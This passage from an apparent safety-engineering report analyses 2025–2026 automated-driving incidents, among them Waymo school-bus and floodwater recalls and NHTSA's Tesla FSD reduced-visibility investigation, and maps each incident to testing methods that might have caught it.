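The January 2026 incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

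Asking for help when uncertain was reasonable, but neither the software fix nor a better-calibrated network would correct a human's wrong answer. An STPA diagram that included the assistant as a controller could have exposed this hazard, and engineers might then have required a second check before the car moved.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that NHTSA's query is not a finding and that the total incident count is hidden.

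That missing count matters because the period after the fix was much longer. If there were ten incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the fix then halved the weekly rate, there would be 20 more over the next 36 school weeks. Two thirds of the incidents would then have come after a fix that partly worked. A majority could also have come after a fix that achieved very little.

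### Driving into floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

The recall covered 3,791 cars. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads, and it left the cause field of the filing blank. Waymo may have chosen this behavior deliberately, because stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision, or the planner's estimate of the danger from the water may have been too low. Nothing in the filing favors either explanation, and it does not mention a learned component.

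An out-of-distribution detector would have added little, because the car had already detected the water. A closed-loop test of the planner is the ML-specific method that comes closest to examining this failure, and pairwise testing fits well among the established methods. If "flooded lane" and "higher-speed road" are both on the list of operating conditions, pairwise testing requires at least one test that combines them. That test would also have to require the car to stop, because a test that only checked for braking, as SMIRK's did, would have passed this car. With the right criterion, testers could plausibly have found the problem beforehand, since flooding is a familiar hazard to human drivers.

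On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. Narrowing the operating conditions is quick, but weather controls would not keep cars off a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

### Tesla in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance feature, so the driver remains responsible. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal.

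FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began moving away from radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise the conditions or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records contained more such crashes, in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that such crashes are under-reported, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

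In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The agency has not established a defect. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking how long the software takes to recognise fog or glare, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also asked for material related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us".

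The delays matter because of the established rule about timing a safety mechanism. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels 153 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 58 metres. The warning must come more than 200 metres before a stationary car, which may be further than anyone can see in fog. The software has to respond to the fog, because if it waits until it has trouble detecting the car ahead, it will be too late.

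NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, so engineers could have tested the cameras in each condition beforehand and measured how long the system took to warn the driver. The machine-learning counterparts to these tests, corruption benchmarks and monitors for degraded or unfamiliar images, could show in which conditions detection fails. Neither set of methods can predict from the images whether a driver will respond. The published findings do not separate the limits of the cameras from errors by the networks that process their images. A better network cannot detect a car if glare has removed all trace of it from the image.

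In a more recent crash, in October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not independently confirmed that the system was active, so the crash should not yet count as evidence.

### Patterns across the cases

In four of these six well-documented cases, engineers could easily have named the situation in advance, and the trouble lay in how the system responded. People cross streets away from crosswalks every day, and school buses, floods and glare are also familiar. Only two cases involved situations that were hard to foresee, a pickup towed at an odd angle and a pedestrian thrown from another car. The six cases are not a representative sample.

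Several systems had detected the person or hazard involved. Cruise's car tracked the pedestrian before the collision, and Waymo's car detected the floodwater. Both would have done well on a test of detection alone.

Objects that briefly disappear also deserve attention. Uber's system discarded the woman's earlier positions, and Cruise's lost sight of the pedestrian under the car. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision after a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily hid the officer. A mistake like the one in the dusk scenario may have contributed to the Cruise and Waymo incidents, but only the Uber findings document that the software discarded earlier information.

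Waymo estimated that every car in its pickup, school-bus and flood recalls had the defect. Its engineers can apply a correction to every car within weeks, but that helps only if the correction works.

Like the school-bus fix, Waymo's fix for freeway construction zones is in doubt. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports a recall earlier in 2026 after cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo resumed freeway service that summer, but three of its cars later entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, California. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, and Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed lanes.

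Showing that such a fix works takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a car mishandled 1 in 1,000 encounters before the fix. By the rule of three, demonstrating a tenfold improvement would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Simulation can supply many of these encounters, but variations on the recorded incidents may all share the cause that engineers have already repaired. A different cause of failure, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant, would remain.

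The causes in the table come from investigators or companies, while the choice of methods and the remaining gaps are this report's analysis. None of the published causes establishes that a neural network was at fault.

| Incident | Stated cause | Nearest established method | Nearest ML-specific method | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Operator did not monitor the road; labels changed and tracking restarted | HAZOP and a unit test of the tracker | Label stability on video | Whether an operator stays attentive |
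| Cruise, 2023 | Car misread a frontal collision as a side impact and pulled over | Event tree or STPA | Error rates of the collision classifier | Too few recordings of similar collisions |
| Waymo and the pickup, 2023 | Wrong prediction of the pickup's motion | HAZOP, mainly in hindsight | Monitoring of prediction errors | Whether an alarm would have come in time |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | New predictions triggered an older priority-vehicle feature | STPA and scenario tests of each release | Comparison of old and new predictors | Causes of the incidents after the fix |
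| Waymo and floodwater, 2026 | Car slowed for detected water but did not stop; underlying cause not given | Pairwise scenario tests | Closed-loop test of the planner | Why the car continued; sudden floods in dry weather |
| Tesla in reduced visibility, investigation open | Suspected failure to detect degraded vision and warn in time | Sensor tests and warning-time analysis | Corruption benchmarks and image monitors | Driver response; crashes missing from the data |
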